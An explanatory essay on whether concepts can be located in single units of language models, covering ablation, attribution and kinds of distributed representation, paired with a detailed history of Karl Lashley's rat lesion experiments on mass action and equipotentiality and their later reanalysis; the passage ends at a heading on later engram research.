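# Lashley's Lesion Experiments, Distributed Memory and the Search for Concepts in Single Units of Neural Networks

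## What it means to locate a concept in a network

An artificial neural network is a program made of many small numerical elements called units. It gets its abilities from training on examples, not from rules that a programmer wrote. A language model is a network that has learned to predict the next word of a text, and a good one will complete "Paris is in" with "France". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have run many experiments that bear on whether removing a single unit would delete the model's knowledge that Paris is in France.

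The American psychologist Karl Lashley cut out parts of rats' cortex to find where a learned habit was stored. He concluded in 1950 that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex, according to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001). Anyone who removes parts one at a time to find where something is stored may fail because no single place holds it.

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found what looks like a counterexample in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They searched seven language models for single units that represent individual people and places. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found a unit in the second of 28 layers that picks out Paris, and the same unit ranked first when they wrote the city's name in other languages. Whether the model's knowledge of Paris is located in that unit depends on how we define "located".

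### Units, layers and directions

A unit computes one number, called its activation, for each input to the network. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed rule to the total. A common rule replaces any negative total with zero. Units that process the same incoming numbers in parallel form a layer, and the next layer takes their activations as its incoming numbers. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. Activations last only while the network processes one input, so any information the network keeps between prompts is stored in its weights.

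Language models combine layers of this kind with attention layers, which carry information from one word position to another. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes a running list of numbers at each position. Every layer takes this list as input and adds to it. A unit's incoming weights therefore determine what activates it, and its outgoing weights determine what it adds to the list.

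Take a made-up layer of three units with two inputs. Input *p* is 1 if the prompt names Paris and 0 if it does not; input *q* is 1 if the prompt is a question. Suppose training has arrived at these weights:

- unit 1 = max(0, *p* + *q*)
- unit 2 = max(0, *q* − *p*)
- unit 3 = max(0, *p* + *q* − 1)

| Prompt | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 1 − unit 2 − unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement about something else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
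| Statement about Paris | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Question about something else | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Question about Paris | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No single unit's value is enough to tell whether the prompt names Paris. Unit 1, for example, is 1 both for a statement about Paris and for a question about something else. But the combination in the last column is 1 exactly when the prompt names Paris. The property "names Paris" is a feature, and the fixed weights (1, −1, −1) are a direction that represents it. Someone who inspected the units one by one would not find one that represents this feature, but a unit in the next layer with those weights would compute it without error.

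A single unit is a direction with weight 1 on that unit and 0 on all the others. Searching for a Paris unit therefore means searching for the special case in which the direction for Paris coincides with one unit. Much early work on networks treated this case as normal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) recounts how researchers then kept finding polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated features. A network may even represent more features than it has units, with overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

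*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) discusses two ambiguities. First, people use "feature" for both a property of the input and the internal part that carries it; it is clearer to keep the word for the property. Second, a network might represent an object, such as Paris, or a whole fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Cleanly removing a unit for Paris would remove the network's information about its river, the Eiffel Tower and the country it is in, whereas removing a unit for the one fact would leave the rest of that information in place. Yona and colleagues looked for units that represent objects.

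### Ablation and attribution

Ablation means switching off or replacing a part of a trained network and seeing what changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the usual forms:

- **Zero ablation** sets the activation to 0.
- **Mean ablation** sets it to its average over a collection of inputs.
- **Resample ablation** runs the network on a different input, records the activation there, and writes that value into the run under study.

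These can give different results even in the toy layer. On the statement about Paris, unit 1 has the value 1 and the combination gives a reading of 1. Setting unit 1 to zero makes the reading 0, so it no longer indicates Paris. Setting it to its average over the four prompts changes nothing, because that average is also 1. With resample ablation, the result depends on the other prompt, since a statement about something else gives unit 1 the value 0 and a question about something else gives it the value 1.

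Heimersheim and Nanda think the mean slightly more principled than zero, which has no special meaning for a unit, and they generally recommend values from another prompt because the experimenter can then choose what differs. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of taking activations from "the capital of Italy is" and inserting them into "the capital of France is". The swap exposes the parts that matter to the difference between Rome and Paris. It is blind to parts that carry what the prompts have in common, such as that the answer is a city. (A badly chosen substitute can also do damage of its own.)

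In some experiments, the choice of replacement value hardly affects the results. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ranked the units of six models by their importance to each of 46 tasks, replaced the values of the top 0.1% with their values on other inputs, and got similar results using means or zeros instead. Removing units important to one language task cut performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, and on tasks outside language by less than 0.5%. The similar results are evidence that the choice matters little for large groups of units and averages over many tasks, but they are weaker evidence for one unit and one fact.

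Attribution is a calculation that gives each part of the network a share of the credit for an output, often without removing anything. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, use a simple version. For a unit with activation *h*, and a model whose most probable next word is *ŷ*, the score is

$$a = \left| \, h \cdot \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h} \, \right|$$

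The second factor is the rate at which the log-probability of the predicted word would change if the activation changed slightly. Multiplying this rate by the full activation estimates the effect of zero ablation, assuming the effect stays proportional as the activation falls to zero. This takes little computation because one forward and one backward pass through the network score every unit. But the estimate can be wrong when the effect isn't proportional. If a unit's effect levels off once its activation passes 1, and its activation is 10, the rate of change is zero, so the unit gets no credit even though removing it might ruin the answer.

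The method is good at finding candidates. Among the 40 units it ranked highest on arithmetic prompts, Shilov and colleagues recovered between 61% and 93% of the units that earlier work had tied to each kind of sum. But a high score does not show that a unit holds a fact. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports a small experiment that copied the activations of 20 high-credit units from one country-and-capital prompt into another. None of the five facts carried over in the five pairs tested. Five pairs are too few to be conclusive, but they illustrate the difference between scoring highly and holding a fact.

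### Four claims about a unit

A claim to have found the unit for a concept may mean that the unit responds to the concept, that the network needs the unit for it, that the unit is enough to produce it, or that the unit alone stores it. Researchers often fail to distinguish these meanings. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that readers could interpret roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence supported. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its findings.

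**The unit responds to the concept.** The evidence for this claim is that the unit's activation is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent, across many wordings. Yona and colleagues picked their candidates this way, ranking every unit by how strongly and consistently it activated across prompts about the same person or place. Such evidence cannot show that the network uses the unit. Millière and Buckner give the example of throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond would not represent the word. High selectivity also does not prove that a code is local, meaning that each item has its own unit. Plaut and McClelland made this point in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, replying to the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, who had cited highly selective neurons in the brain as support for local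 codes. They objected that Bowers was considering too narrow a range of distributed codes.

The evidence that a network needs a unit for some behaviour is that ablating the unit harms that behaviour and spares comparable ones. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports a clean result of this kind in a network that fills in number puzzles. The experimenters chose 1,000 boards on which two cells each had a single permissible digit, then set the unit or units for one cell to their mean. The probability of the right digit in that cell fell by 0.59 and its raw score fell by 11.4, while the raw score for the other cell rose by 0.66.

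The evidence for the Paris unit and similar units comes from a slightly different test, in which Yona and colleagues multiplied activations by negative numbers. When they multiplied the activation of the Barack Obama unit by −3, a score for recall of facts about Obama dropped from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. By this test, 131 of 200 units, including the Paris one, had a selective effect on their own person, place or thing. But multiplying by −3 both removes the unit's normal contribution and adds three times that contribution with the sign reversed. The result shows that the unit strongly affects recall, but it is weaker evidence that recall would fail if the unit were simply missing.

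An experimenter can support the claim that a unit is enough by supplying its activation where the concept is absent and finding that the behaviour appears. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with the letter X ("Who is the spouse of X?"), put the average of many entities at that position, and then set the one unit to a value typical of the missing name. On 109 questions that the model could normally answer, the right answer was among its top five guesses 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% with the average alone or with another entity's unit. They tuned the strength of the intervention separately for each entity, which probably inflates the result.

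"Enough" also has to mean enough while the rest of the network is running. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a part as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that part is active, but the test it gives leaves the other parts running too. An injected Paris signal produces "France" only because the later layers convert it into that answer.

Whether a network needs a unit to produce an output is a separate question from whether that unit is enough to produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with two imaginary circuits. If an output requires both A and B, removing either one breaks it, and restoring only one does not bring it back. If either A or B will do, removing one changes nothing, and restoring one is enough. Shilov and colleagues found something close to the second circuit in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, where six units make the model follow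 the word "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. The researchers switched off all the other units in the same six layers, except a few that are nearly always active, and tested every subset of the six units. They measured the damage as KL divergence, which is 0 when the model's probabilities for the next word are unchanged. The divergence was 4.56 with none of the six units active and 0.68 with only one of them, in layer 14, so that unit was nearly enough by itself. But it was hardly needed, because the divergence was below 0.07 when the researchers removed it and kept the other five.

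**The unit alone stores the concept.** This is the strongest claim, and no single observation is enough to support it. Removing the unit has to delete the concept, nothing else in the network may be able to supply it, and the weights that learning changed have to be the unit's own. Neuroscientists face the same difficulty with engrams, the physical traces of memories. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* lists correlation, blockade and mimicry as the evidence normally required. These correspond to showing that a unit responds to the concept, is necessary for it and is sufficient for it. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes cells that pass comparable tests only as "harboring, or at the very least processing, a component of an engram".

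*The search for a hippocampal engram* explains the caution with an example. Suppose that certain neurons fire at photos of your mother, that stimulating them brings her to mind, and that after a phone call they also fire at photos of a red sports car. The connections that changed to link the car to your mother may lie upstream of those neurons, on the path that now leads from the car to them. Similarly, a unit in a network may respond to Paris, contribute to answers about Paris and be able to evoke them, while the weights that link Paris to France lie in later layers. Yona and colleagues describe their units as access points to distributed circuits. Some units also serve more than one item. In their results, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a unit, as do Troy and Helen of Troy.

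### Three meanings of "distributed"

A concept with no unit of its own is usually called "distributed", but that word is also ambiguous. The philosopher Tim van Gelder complained in his thesis *Distributed Representation* that researchers' accounts of distribution were as diverse as the places where they claimed to find it. He proposed that it essentially means several contents sharing the same resources. Others use the word to mean that one item is spread over many units, or that the system keeps several copies of it.

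Removing one unit has a different effect in each case. In the invented example below, the numbers in brackets show each unit's contribution to the score for the right answer. Both cities start with a score of 12. Later layers add these contributions, except in the last row, where they take the larger of the two copies.

| Arrangement | Units for Paris | Units for Rome | Scores without unit 1 | Scores without units 1 and 2 |
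|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per city | 1 (12) | 4 (12) | Paris 0, Rome 12 | Paris 0, Rome 12 |
| Spread over many units | 1, 2, 3 (4 each) | 4, 5, 6 (4 each) | Paris 8, Rome 12 | Paris 4, Rome 12 |
| Units shared with other items | 1, 2 (6 each) | 1, 3 (6 each) | Paris 6, Rome 6 | Paris 0, Rome 6 |
| Several copies | 1, 2 (12 each) | 4, 5 (12 each) | Paris 12, Rome 12 | Paris 0, Rome 12 |

When a concept is spread across units, removing one causes only a partial loss. Whether a fall from 12 to 8 in the correct answer's score counts as forgetting depends on the best wrong answer. If that scores 10, the model now gets the question wrong, but if it scores 5, the model still answers correctly and an experimenter looking only at the answers would miss the loss. When Paris and Rome share a unit, removing it also damages what the model knows about Rome, which an experimenter who tested only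 Paris would miss. (The shared row also involves some spreading, because a single unit that came on equally for both cities could not tell them apart.) When there are copies, removing the first has no visible effect. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes more generally that redundant pathways can make a feature look dispensable when the model does use it.

Trained networks show both sharing and something like copying. In *GKnow* (2026), ablating units that an attribution method had linked to gender also made the model worse at factual gender, in some cases enough to flip its answer. This is perhaps a mild form of sharing, since stereotypes and facts about gender both involve the concept of gender. A research note from the AI company Anthropic distinguishes composition, in which items overlap because they are built from the same meaningful parts, from superposition,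 in which the overlapping features may be unrelated.

The six units for "an" behave like imperfect copies of one another. Removing any one of them has almost no effect. Removing the layer-14 unit and one particular partner raises the divergence to 0.65, and removing a third unit as well raises it to 2.20. Another group in the same model, which copies a name from earlier in the text, lacks this redundancy, and removing one of its units raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

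## Lashley's lesion experiments on rats

Lashley began his search expecting each habit to have its own place in the cortex. He had studied with John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, who held that an animal learns a response by forming a particular set of connections. According to Thompson's encyclopedia entry *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)*, Lashley therefore thought it should be possible to find where in the cortex those connections had changed. In the earliest experiments, Lashley trained the rats and Shepherd Franz removed parts of their brains, according to W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*.

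### The theory of fixed connections

By 1930 Lashley had turned against the theory he started from. In that theory, as Lashley (1930) described it in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, nerve impulses run from the sense organs to the muscles over definite paths, and a habit consists of connections between a limited number of neurons, which take part every time the animal performs it. He compared this to a telephone system, where only certain wires join any two telephones. He admitted that few neurologists would accept so bare a statement, since they could point to the vast number of neurons and the ways they excite and inhibit one another. But he thought the theory explained nothing without the assumption that individual neurons are specialised for particular functions.

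Some of Lashley's evidence came from rats with intact brains. After learning to tell apart white figures on a black background, they still chose correctly when he swapped black and white or showed them only outlines. In many such cases, the new stimulus excites none of the retinal cells that were active during training, so the habit can't be a path that starts from those cells. A rat's movements also vary in a maze it knows. It may gallop through on one run and shuffle along sniffing on the next. Rats with an injured cerebellum may roll through the maze, but they still keep to the correct route.

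These observations are stronger evidence against a path with a fixed beginning and end than against specialised neurons in the middle. The Paris unit that Yona and colleagues found responds to the city's name in several languages, so one element can respond to different inputs if earlier stages bring them together. Lashley pointed out that a shifted image would excite different neurons in the visual cortex too, and concluded that no point between sense organ and muscle could be fixed. His example doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because it concerns only the part of the cortex that maps the retina.

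He also cut connections without removing much tissue. Linear cuts between areas of the cortex, or within one area, rarely had any effect he could detect. The most capable rat he had ever studied had a cortex he had divided along the whole length of each hemisphere. In other rats, he cut one half of the spinal cord high up and the other half lower down, which interrupted every long fibre above the centres that move the limbs. Three months later, these rats could walk in a coordinated way and turn when touched on the head.

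Lashley's most direct evidence came from removing cortex. Small lesions had no effect or only a brief one. After larger lesions, the loss of a habit was proportional to the amount of cortex destroyed and, within wide limits, did not depend on its location. Lashley saw two possible explanations: the neurons that serve a habit might be "widely and uniformly scattered", or there might be no specialised neurons. He favoured the second and concluded that memory is a property of the total mass of tissue. But his results fit the first equally well, because if specialised neurons are scattered evenly, a lesion that removes 30% of the cortex removes about 30% of them wherever it is.

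*Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche* recounts Lashley's speculation that if a surgeon could slice off the cortex, turn it through 180 degrees and let the cut fibres join up at random, the animal's behaviour might hardly change. Sperry, who worked under Lashley for five years, held the opposite view, that individual neurons and their connections have specific functions.

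### The maze retention experiment

Lashley's best-known experiment on retention appeared in his 1929 monograph *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence*. It used Maze III, an enclosed maze with eight blind alleys in which the correct route turns right and left alternately. Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, quotes Lashley's account of the procedure:

1. The rat got used to eating in the food compartment.
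2. It ran the maze once on the first day and five times a day after that, until it had made ten runs in a row without an error.
3. It had ten days without training. Lashley then retrained it to the same standard, which showed how much it forgot in ten days with an intact brain.
4. He operated immediately after this retest.
5. Ten days after the operation he retrained the rat again, stopping at ten errorless runs in a row or at 150 trials.

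The errors in the last step, compared with those in the third, measure what the lesion cost the rat.

He then had to measure the lesion. *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning* (Lashley, 1926) describes the method he used in an earlier experiment. He removed the brain, hardened it, cut it into slices and sketched the damage every quarter of a millimetre. The surface of a rat's cortex has no markings to show where a slice came from, so he used structures inside the brain to place each slice on a standard diagram. He then divided the damaged area of the diagram by its whole area to get the percentage of cortex destroyed. Repeated measurements of the same brain indicated an accuracy of about 5%, and he called the method crude. An error of that size matters for small lesions, because it could make a 10% lesion look like a 5% one.

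In the 1929 experiment, no rat that lost less than 10% of its cortex showed a significant loss of the maze habit, wherever the lesion was, and serious loss was rare below 15%. Lashley drew two principles from results like these. The first, **mass action**, is that the loss of ability depends on how much tissue the lesion destroys. The second, **equipotentiality**, is that, within limits, any part of an area can serve the function of the whole area.

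### A habit with a place of its own

Lashley's 1926 experiments used a simpler habit. A rat had to enter a lighted compartment, where it found food, and avoid a dark one, where it was punished. Training ended after thirty correct choices in a row. All the lesions were in the occipital region, the back third of the cortex, which contains the visual area.

Lashley trained 48 rats after the operation. They needed 122 trials on average, compared with 128 for rats with intact brains, and the size of the lesion did not affect how fast they learned. He trained another 49 rats before operating on them. When he retested them a week after training, before the operation, they averaged 1.4 errors. A week after the operation they averaged 13.7, and the rats with the largest lesions did worst.

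Lashley used the contrast between the two sets of rats to answer the objection that the lesions had only made the animals partly blind. Blindness would have slowed the rats that learned after the operation just as much, but they learned at the normal rate. So the lesion had destroyed something that maintained the old habit, rather than the ability to see light. The rats were not still suffering from shock either, since ten more animals left for two weeks after the operation instead of one did no better than rats with comparable lesions in the main experiment.

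To test whether the visual area has a vital spot that larger lesions are more likely to hit, Lashley overlaid the diagrams of the lesions. The seven rats that had lost most of the habit shared damage to one region, on the upper surface of both hemispheres. But seven other rats had lost that region completely and made no more than two errors. He then combined the lesions of the 21 rats that made five errors or fewer. These covered the whole occipital third except for one edge of the right hemisphere, and he concluded that no vital spot could have escaped damage.

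The second comparison could miss a vital spot that exists in both hemispheres, because some of the lesions were asymmetrical. If either copy was enough, one rat could lose the left copy and another the right, and both would keep the habit. The combined diagram would then show both copies destroyed even though no rat had lost both. The first comparison avoids this problem, but only for the region it covers.

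Lashley also asked whether the habit vanished once the damage passed some critical amount. He split the 49 rats into thirds by lesion size. Within each third, rats with larger lesions still tended to make more errors, but the tendency was too weak to be reliable in the third with the smallest lesions. This gradual loss fits better with a habit spread over the area than with one stored there in a few complete copies.

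The habit was still localized to one region, about a third of the cortex. Large lesions made separately in the front, side or upper middle of the cortex had no significant effect on the habit, so the parts were interchangeable only within that region.

### Tasks where size mattered and tasks where it did not

In 1933 Lashley and Wiley, in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, a later paper in the same series, brought together the results of earlier experiments by several researchers. For each task they gave the correlation between the size of the lesion and the rats' scores, usually their errors. Their own calculations used rank correlation. The experimenter ranks the *n* rats once by lesion size and once by errors, takes the difference *d* between each rat's two ranks, and computes

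$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The result is 1 if the two orders are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated. These are some of the values they listed:

| Task | Learning after the lesion | Retention of a habit learned before it |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with 8 blind alleys | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Maze with 3 blind alleys | 0.65 | not listed |
| Maze with 1 blind alley | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Choosing light over dark | 0.08 | 0.72 |
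| Choosing between two lights | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Delayed alternation | −0.02 | 0.54 |

The full list has 22 values. Thirteen are above 0.50, six are below 0.10 and three lie in between. Lashley and Wiley discounted all three. One fell to zero after a correction for impaired movement, one was 0.49, just below 0.50, and the third came from the maze with a single blind alley, which they considered unreliable. They took the gap as evidence that the high values were genuine, since sampling error would have scattered the values evenly around zero.

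The gap also means that mass action never held for every task. The list includes a zero for visual acuity and pattern vision, and Lashley had reported critical areas for pattern vision in 1931. Lashley and Wiley wrote that some abilities depend on a particular area in an all-or-nothing way. Citing Lashley for the claim that the brain has no localised functions therefore leaves out his own evidence for localisation.

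The row for light and dark matters for any search that works by removing parts. The habit depends on the visual cortex if the rat learned it with that cortex in place, but a rat without the cortex learns the task in some other way. An experimenter who operated first and trained afterwards would have found a correlation of 0.08 and might have wrongly concluded that the visual cortex has nothing to do with the habit.

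### The shape of the curve

How fast does learning get worse as the lesion grows? The psychologist L. L. Thurstone reanalysed Lashley's 1929 results for Maze III and, as Lashley and Wiley report, fitted the formula

$$k = aC^6$$

where *k* is the efficiency of learning, *C* is the fraction of the cortex left intact and *a* is a constant. A rat that has lost 10% of its cortex has *C* = 0.9, and 0.9 multiplied by itself six times is 0.53, so it learns at 53% of the normal rate. Losing 20% leaves 26% of the rate. Losing half leaves less than 2%.

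The steep sixth-power curve doesn't establish that the store is diffuse. Suppose that learning the maze required six small structures, all intact, and that lesions fell at random. If a lesion destroyed 10% of the cortex, each structure would survive with a probability of about 0.9, and all six with a probability of about 0.9⁶. The average rate of learning would then follow Thurstone's curve even though each structure had a precise location. Distinguishing this account from a diffuse store would require looking at individual rats, because on this account each rat would either learn normally or fail.

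Lashley and Wiley wanted more animals, so that they could settle the shape of the curve. They trained 127 rats with lesions and 60 without. Each rat learned one of four mazes, with 4, 8, 12 or 16 blind alleys, and nearly all then learned a fifth maze with 8. Electrical contacts in the floor recorded the errors. The experimenters reconstructed each lesion without knowing how the rat had scored, and as far as possible they trained the rats without knowing what operation each had undergone. (They admitted that nobody could mistake a rat with a very large lesion.)

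On average the rats with lesions had lost 20 to 25% of the cortex, and they made between 7 and 17 times as many errors as the others. Even rats that had lost less than 10% made about one and a half times the normal number. On the fifth maze, the averages rose from 33 errors for intact rats to 53, 143, 293 and 449 for rats that had lost up to 10, 20, 30 and 40%. There was no size at which the errors suddenly jumped, and Lashley and Wiley put earlier signs of such a jump down to small samples. Their best-fitting curve was

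$$E = 38.39 \, e^{0.0698L}$$

where *E* is the number of errors and *L* the percentage of cortex destroyed. According to this formula, errors double with about every 10% of the cortex that a rat loses. It can be compared with Thurstone's if we assume that a rat learning at half the normal rate makes twice as many errors.

| Cortex destroyed | Rate of learning left (Thurstone) | Errors relative to an intact rat (Thurstone) | Errors relative to an intact rat (Lashley and Wiley) |
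|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 1.9 times | 2.0 times |
| 20% | 26% | 3.8 times | 4.0 times |
| 30% | 12% | 8.5 times | 8.1 times |
| 50% | 1.6% | 64 times | 33 times |

The two agree closely up to 30% and then diverge. Few rats had lesions of 50% or more, so there is too little data in that range to choose between them, and Lashley and Wiley attached no significance to the exact form of the curve. The data do support the conclusion that each additional loss of cortex does more damage than the last.

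Individual rats varied widely, but they did not divide into normal learners and failures, as they would have if six vital structures explained the curve. After the first trial in the fifth maze, one rat that had lost 44% of its cortex made 99 errors, and another that had lost 42% made 1,144. Lashley and Wiley listed 14 rats that did far better than their lesions would predict. For almost every one, they could find another rat with a nearly identical lesion and a poor record. Neither the location nor the depth of the damage explained the difference, and they had no explanation that satisfied them.

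Luck probably did not determine the injured rats' scores, because their scores in one maze closely predicted their scores in the next. The correlations were between 0.84 and 0.92, higher than any between errors and lesion size. Lashley and Wiley inferred that maze scores were a more accurate measure of some real effect of the lesion than its surface area was. They did not know what that effect was. Lashley had earlier suggested a loss of general intelligence, but they now considered this unproven.

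The new experiment did not reproduce Lashley's 1929 finding that lesions made complex mazes disproportionately harder. In 1929, relative to a maze with one blind alley, mazes with three and eight had difficulties of 2.2 and 6.5 for intact rats, but 3.5 and 20.6 for injured ones. In the new experiment, the relative difficulties of the four mazes were nearly the same for both groups, at 1, 3.0, 3.9 and 5.5 for intact rats and 1, 3.7, 4.2 and 5.6 for injured rats. The correlation between lesion size and errors was also lower in the longest maze (0.60) than in the shortest (0.80), the reverse of the 1929 pattern. Lashley and Wiley could not tell whether the results differed because the earlier mazes had varied in kind as well as length, because the earlier rats included more with very large lesions, or because those rats had been hindered by starting on the hardest maze.

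### Whether the place of the lesion mattered

Equipotentiality was harder to test than mass action because a large lesion covers many areas. To separate their effects, Lashley and Wiley selected 51 rats whose damage was almost entirely in one area. These rats formed four groups, each of which had lost about 16% of the cortex on average.

| Area with most of the damage | Rats | Average errors in the fifth maze | Correlation of errors with lesion size |
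|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 11 | 154 | 0.66 |
| Touch and body sense | 14 | 173 | 0.58 |
| Visual | 13 | 157 | 0.36 |
| Auditory | 13 | 92 | 0.07 |
| No lesion | 60 | 33 | none |

Damage to any area slowed learning, and three areas were about equally important. Damage to the auditory area slowed learning less, and larger lesions there were no worse than smaller ones. Lashley and Wiley thought the difference was probably real but statistically weak, and they called their data inconclusive on whether all areas are equivalent.

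*Looking at nerves, seeing the mind* describes a 1937 experiment that gave Lashley some independent support. The Chinese psychologist Yu-Chuan Tsang removed half of the cortex from newborn rats, in four different patterns, and later trained them in a maze. Like Lashley, he concluded that maze learning is not localised. But he also noted that two widely separated pieces of cortex worked less well than a single piece, so the amount of tissue was not the only thing that mattered.

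Lashley's 1929 retention results held up less well when Thomas reanalyzed them four decades later. He grouped the rats by lesion size and compared each group's errors before and after the operation using the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one set of scores tends to rank above another.

| Cortex destroyed | Rats | Errors after the operation, compared with before | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5–4.9% | 5 | No significant difference | not given |
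| 6.1–8.7% | 5 | Fewer | .004 |
| 9.7–11.0% | 5 | More | .008 |
| 11.6–14.9% | 13 | More | below .002 |

So a lesion of just under 10% could damage the habit, less than the 15% other researchers had used as a rule of thumb. This alone would only lower the threshold, but all five rats in the 9.7–11.0% group had lesions confined to the parietal and occipital cortex, towards the back of the brain. Thomas therefore divided the 13 rats in the next group by location. Five had damage in the same region and made significantly more errors than before, as did four whose lesions covered some parietal cortex together with frontal or temporal cortex. Errors did not increase significantly in the remaining four, which had little or no damage to the parietal and occipital cortex.

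Thomas concluded that the effect of parietal damage on retention of the maze is relatively independent of the lesion's total size. He also noted that some of Lashley's rats made few errors despite losing as much as 31% of their cortex, and that their lesions had mostly spared the parietal region. Lashley had noticed this but dismissed it, because the region was also undamaged in many rats that lost the habit. Thomas replied that the parietal region could still be more important than other regions, even if damage elsewhere can also cause the loss of a habit.

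His reply is sound, but the statistics behind his own claim are weak. With only four rats, failing to find a difference means little, and he chose the subgroups after seeing the data. He also acknowledged a contrary result: the rats with the smallest lesions had damage in the parietal and occipital region and lost nothing, so the amount destroyed must matter even there.

Thomas and Weir (1975) provided better evidence with a new experiment, reported in *The effects of lesions in the frontal or posterior association cortex*. They repeated Lashley's procedure with 22 rats and made small lesions in places they had chosen in advance. Six rats lost part of the parietal cortex, six lost cortex on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and five lost the frontal pole, at the front tip of the brain. The other five had a sham operation, in which the surgeon opened the scalp but left the brain intact.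 Rats with parietal or inner frontal lesions made significantly more errors than before surgery, while the frontal pole and sham groups made slightly fewer.

The parietal lesions covered 5 to 10% of the cortex, and frontal-pole lesions of similar size had no such effect. This is strong evidence against equipotentiality for small lesions, in the same maze that had supported it. The inner frontal lesions point to another weakness in Lashley's work. Thomas and Weir point out that he left the inner surfaces of the cortex out of his percentages, so damage there would not have counted towards the size of a lesion.

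These results support mass action more strongly than equipotentiality. Thomas and Weir's lesions caused small losses compared with those in Lashley's rats with lesions above 15% of the cortex. The location of a small lesion matters, but a large lesion does much more harm than a small one, even when the small one is in a sensitive place. An earlier replication by Burton Rosner did not detect the effect of location, perhaps because its smallest lesion covered 17.9% of the cortex, as Thomas reports.

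### The objection from many cues

The psychologist Walter Hunter proposed in 1930 that localised functions could produce Lashley's results without mass action. A rat in a maze can use sight, touch, smell, hearing and the feel of its own movements. If each kind of cue has its own area of cortex, any sizeable lesion will remove some of the cues, and a larger lesion will remove more. The rat's errors will then rise with the size of the lesion, and the lesion's location will make little difference, even though the storage is not diffuse.

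In reply, Lashley and Wiley cite Lashley's finding that depriving rats of their senses had a relatively slight effect on maze learning compared with lesions in the sensory areas. If the rats in the visual group had done badly only because they lacked visual cues, blinding rats should have impaired learning about as much. They added that lesions in the motor, touch and visual areas slowed learning by similar amounts, whereas the effects of losing different senses were less equal.

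A later experiment separated the two kinds of loss more clearly. Mosby's *Notes on Lashley's search for the engram* summarises Lashley's 1950 paper, which described blind rats that had learned a maze without visual cues. When he removed their visual cortex, they could no longer master it. The rats were already blind, so the visual cortex must have contributed something other than sight.

This answers the simple form of Hunter's objection, but it doesn't establish equipotentiality. The visual cortex might do some specific job, such as keeping track of where things are, that a blind rat needs as much as a sighted one. Lashley and Wiley considered a version of this idea, that sensory areas contribute to maze learning in ways other than processing sensory input, and thought it possible, though they had no direct evidence for it. The experiments on light and dark are harder for Hunter to explain,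 because that task involved only one sense. Lashley had checked in a sample of the rats that they were not using heat, smell or sound, and the loss of the habit still grew with lesion size.

### What Lashley concluded in 1950

Lashley reviewed more than thirty years of this work in *In Search of the Engram*. By then he had extended it to monkeys, which learned to open boxes with various latches. Mosby recounts that after Lashley removed the motor areas of their cortex, the monkeys needed time to recover, but 12 weeks later they opened the boxes as before. Destroying their prefrontal cortex did not remove the habit either. Lashley concluded that memory traces do not run across the cortex as well-defined paths from sense organ to muscle, and that the so-called association areas do not store particular memories.

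The results frustrated Lashley. In a passage that Thompson quotes, he wrote that the experiments had taught him a good deal about "what and where the memory trace is not", and that he sometimes felt "the necessary conclusion is that learning is just not possible". He had tried other ideas, including one in 1942 that memories might resemble the interference patterns of waves.

In Mosby's summary, Lashley proposed only that equivalent traces of a habit seem to form in several parts of the brain at once, or else that the brain can somehow fill in the gaps. His results can't settle whether the brain keeps several copies or spreads one trace over an area. Habits survive many different small lesions, which fits several copies, but the loss grows steadily with the size of the lesion, which fits a spread trace. A large number of imperfect copies would produce both results.

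Lashley claimed that memories were distributed only within functional areas, not over the whole brain. A rat that loses its entire visual cortex loses the habit of choosing light over dark, but it can relearn it. According to Mosby, it can't relearn the habit if it also loses parts of the thalamus and the optic tectum, two structures below the cortex. Lashley therefore left open the possibility that the paths he had failed to find in the cortex ran through lower centres. He also noted that his experiments tested trained habits, which are only a small part of memory, and he expected the traces of richer memories to be even more complicated.

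## Later searches for memory traces in the brain

A lesion removes everything in one patch of tissue, whether or not it is involved in the habit. After Lashley, researchers developed more precise methods and often studied simpler habits. They found small regions and particular sets of cells on which a memory depends.

### A learned blink

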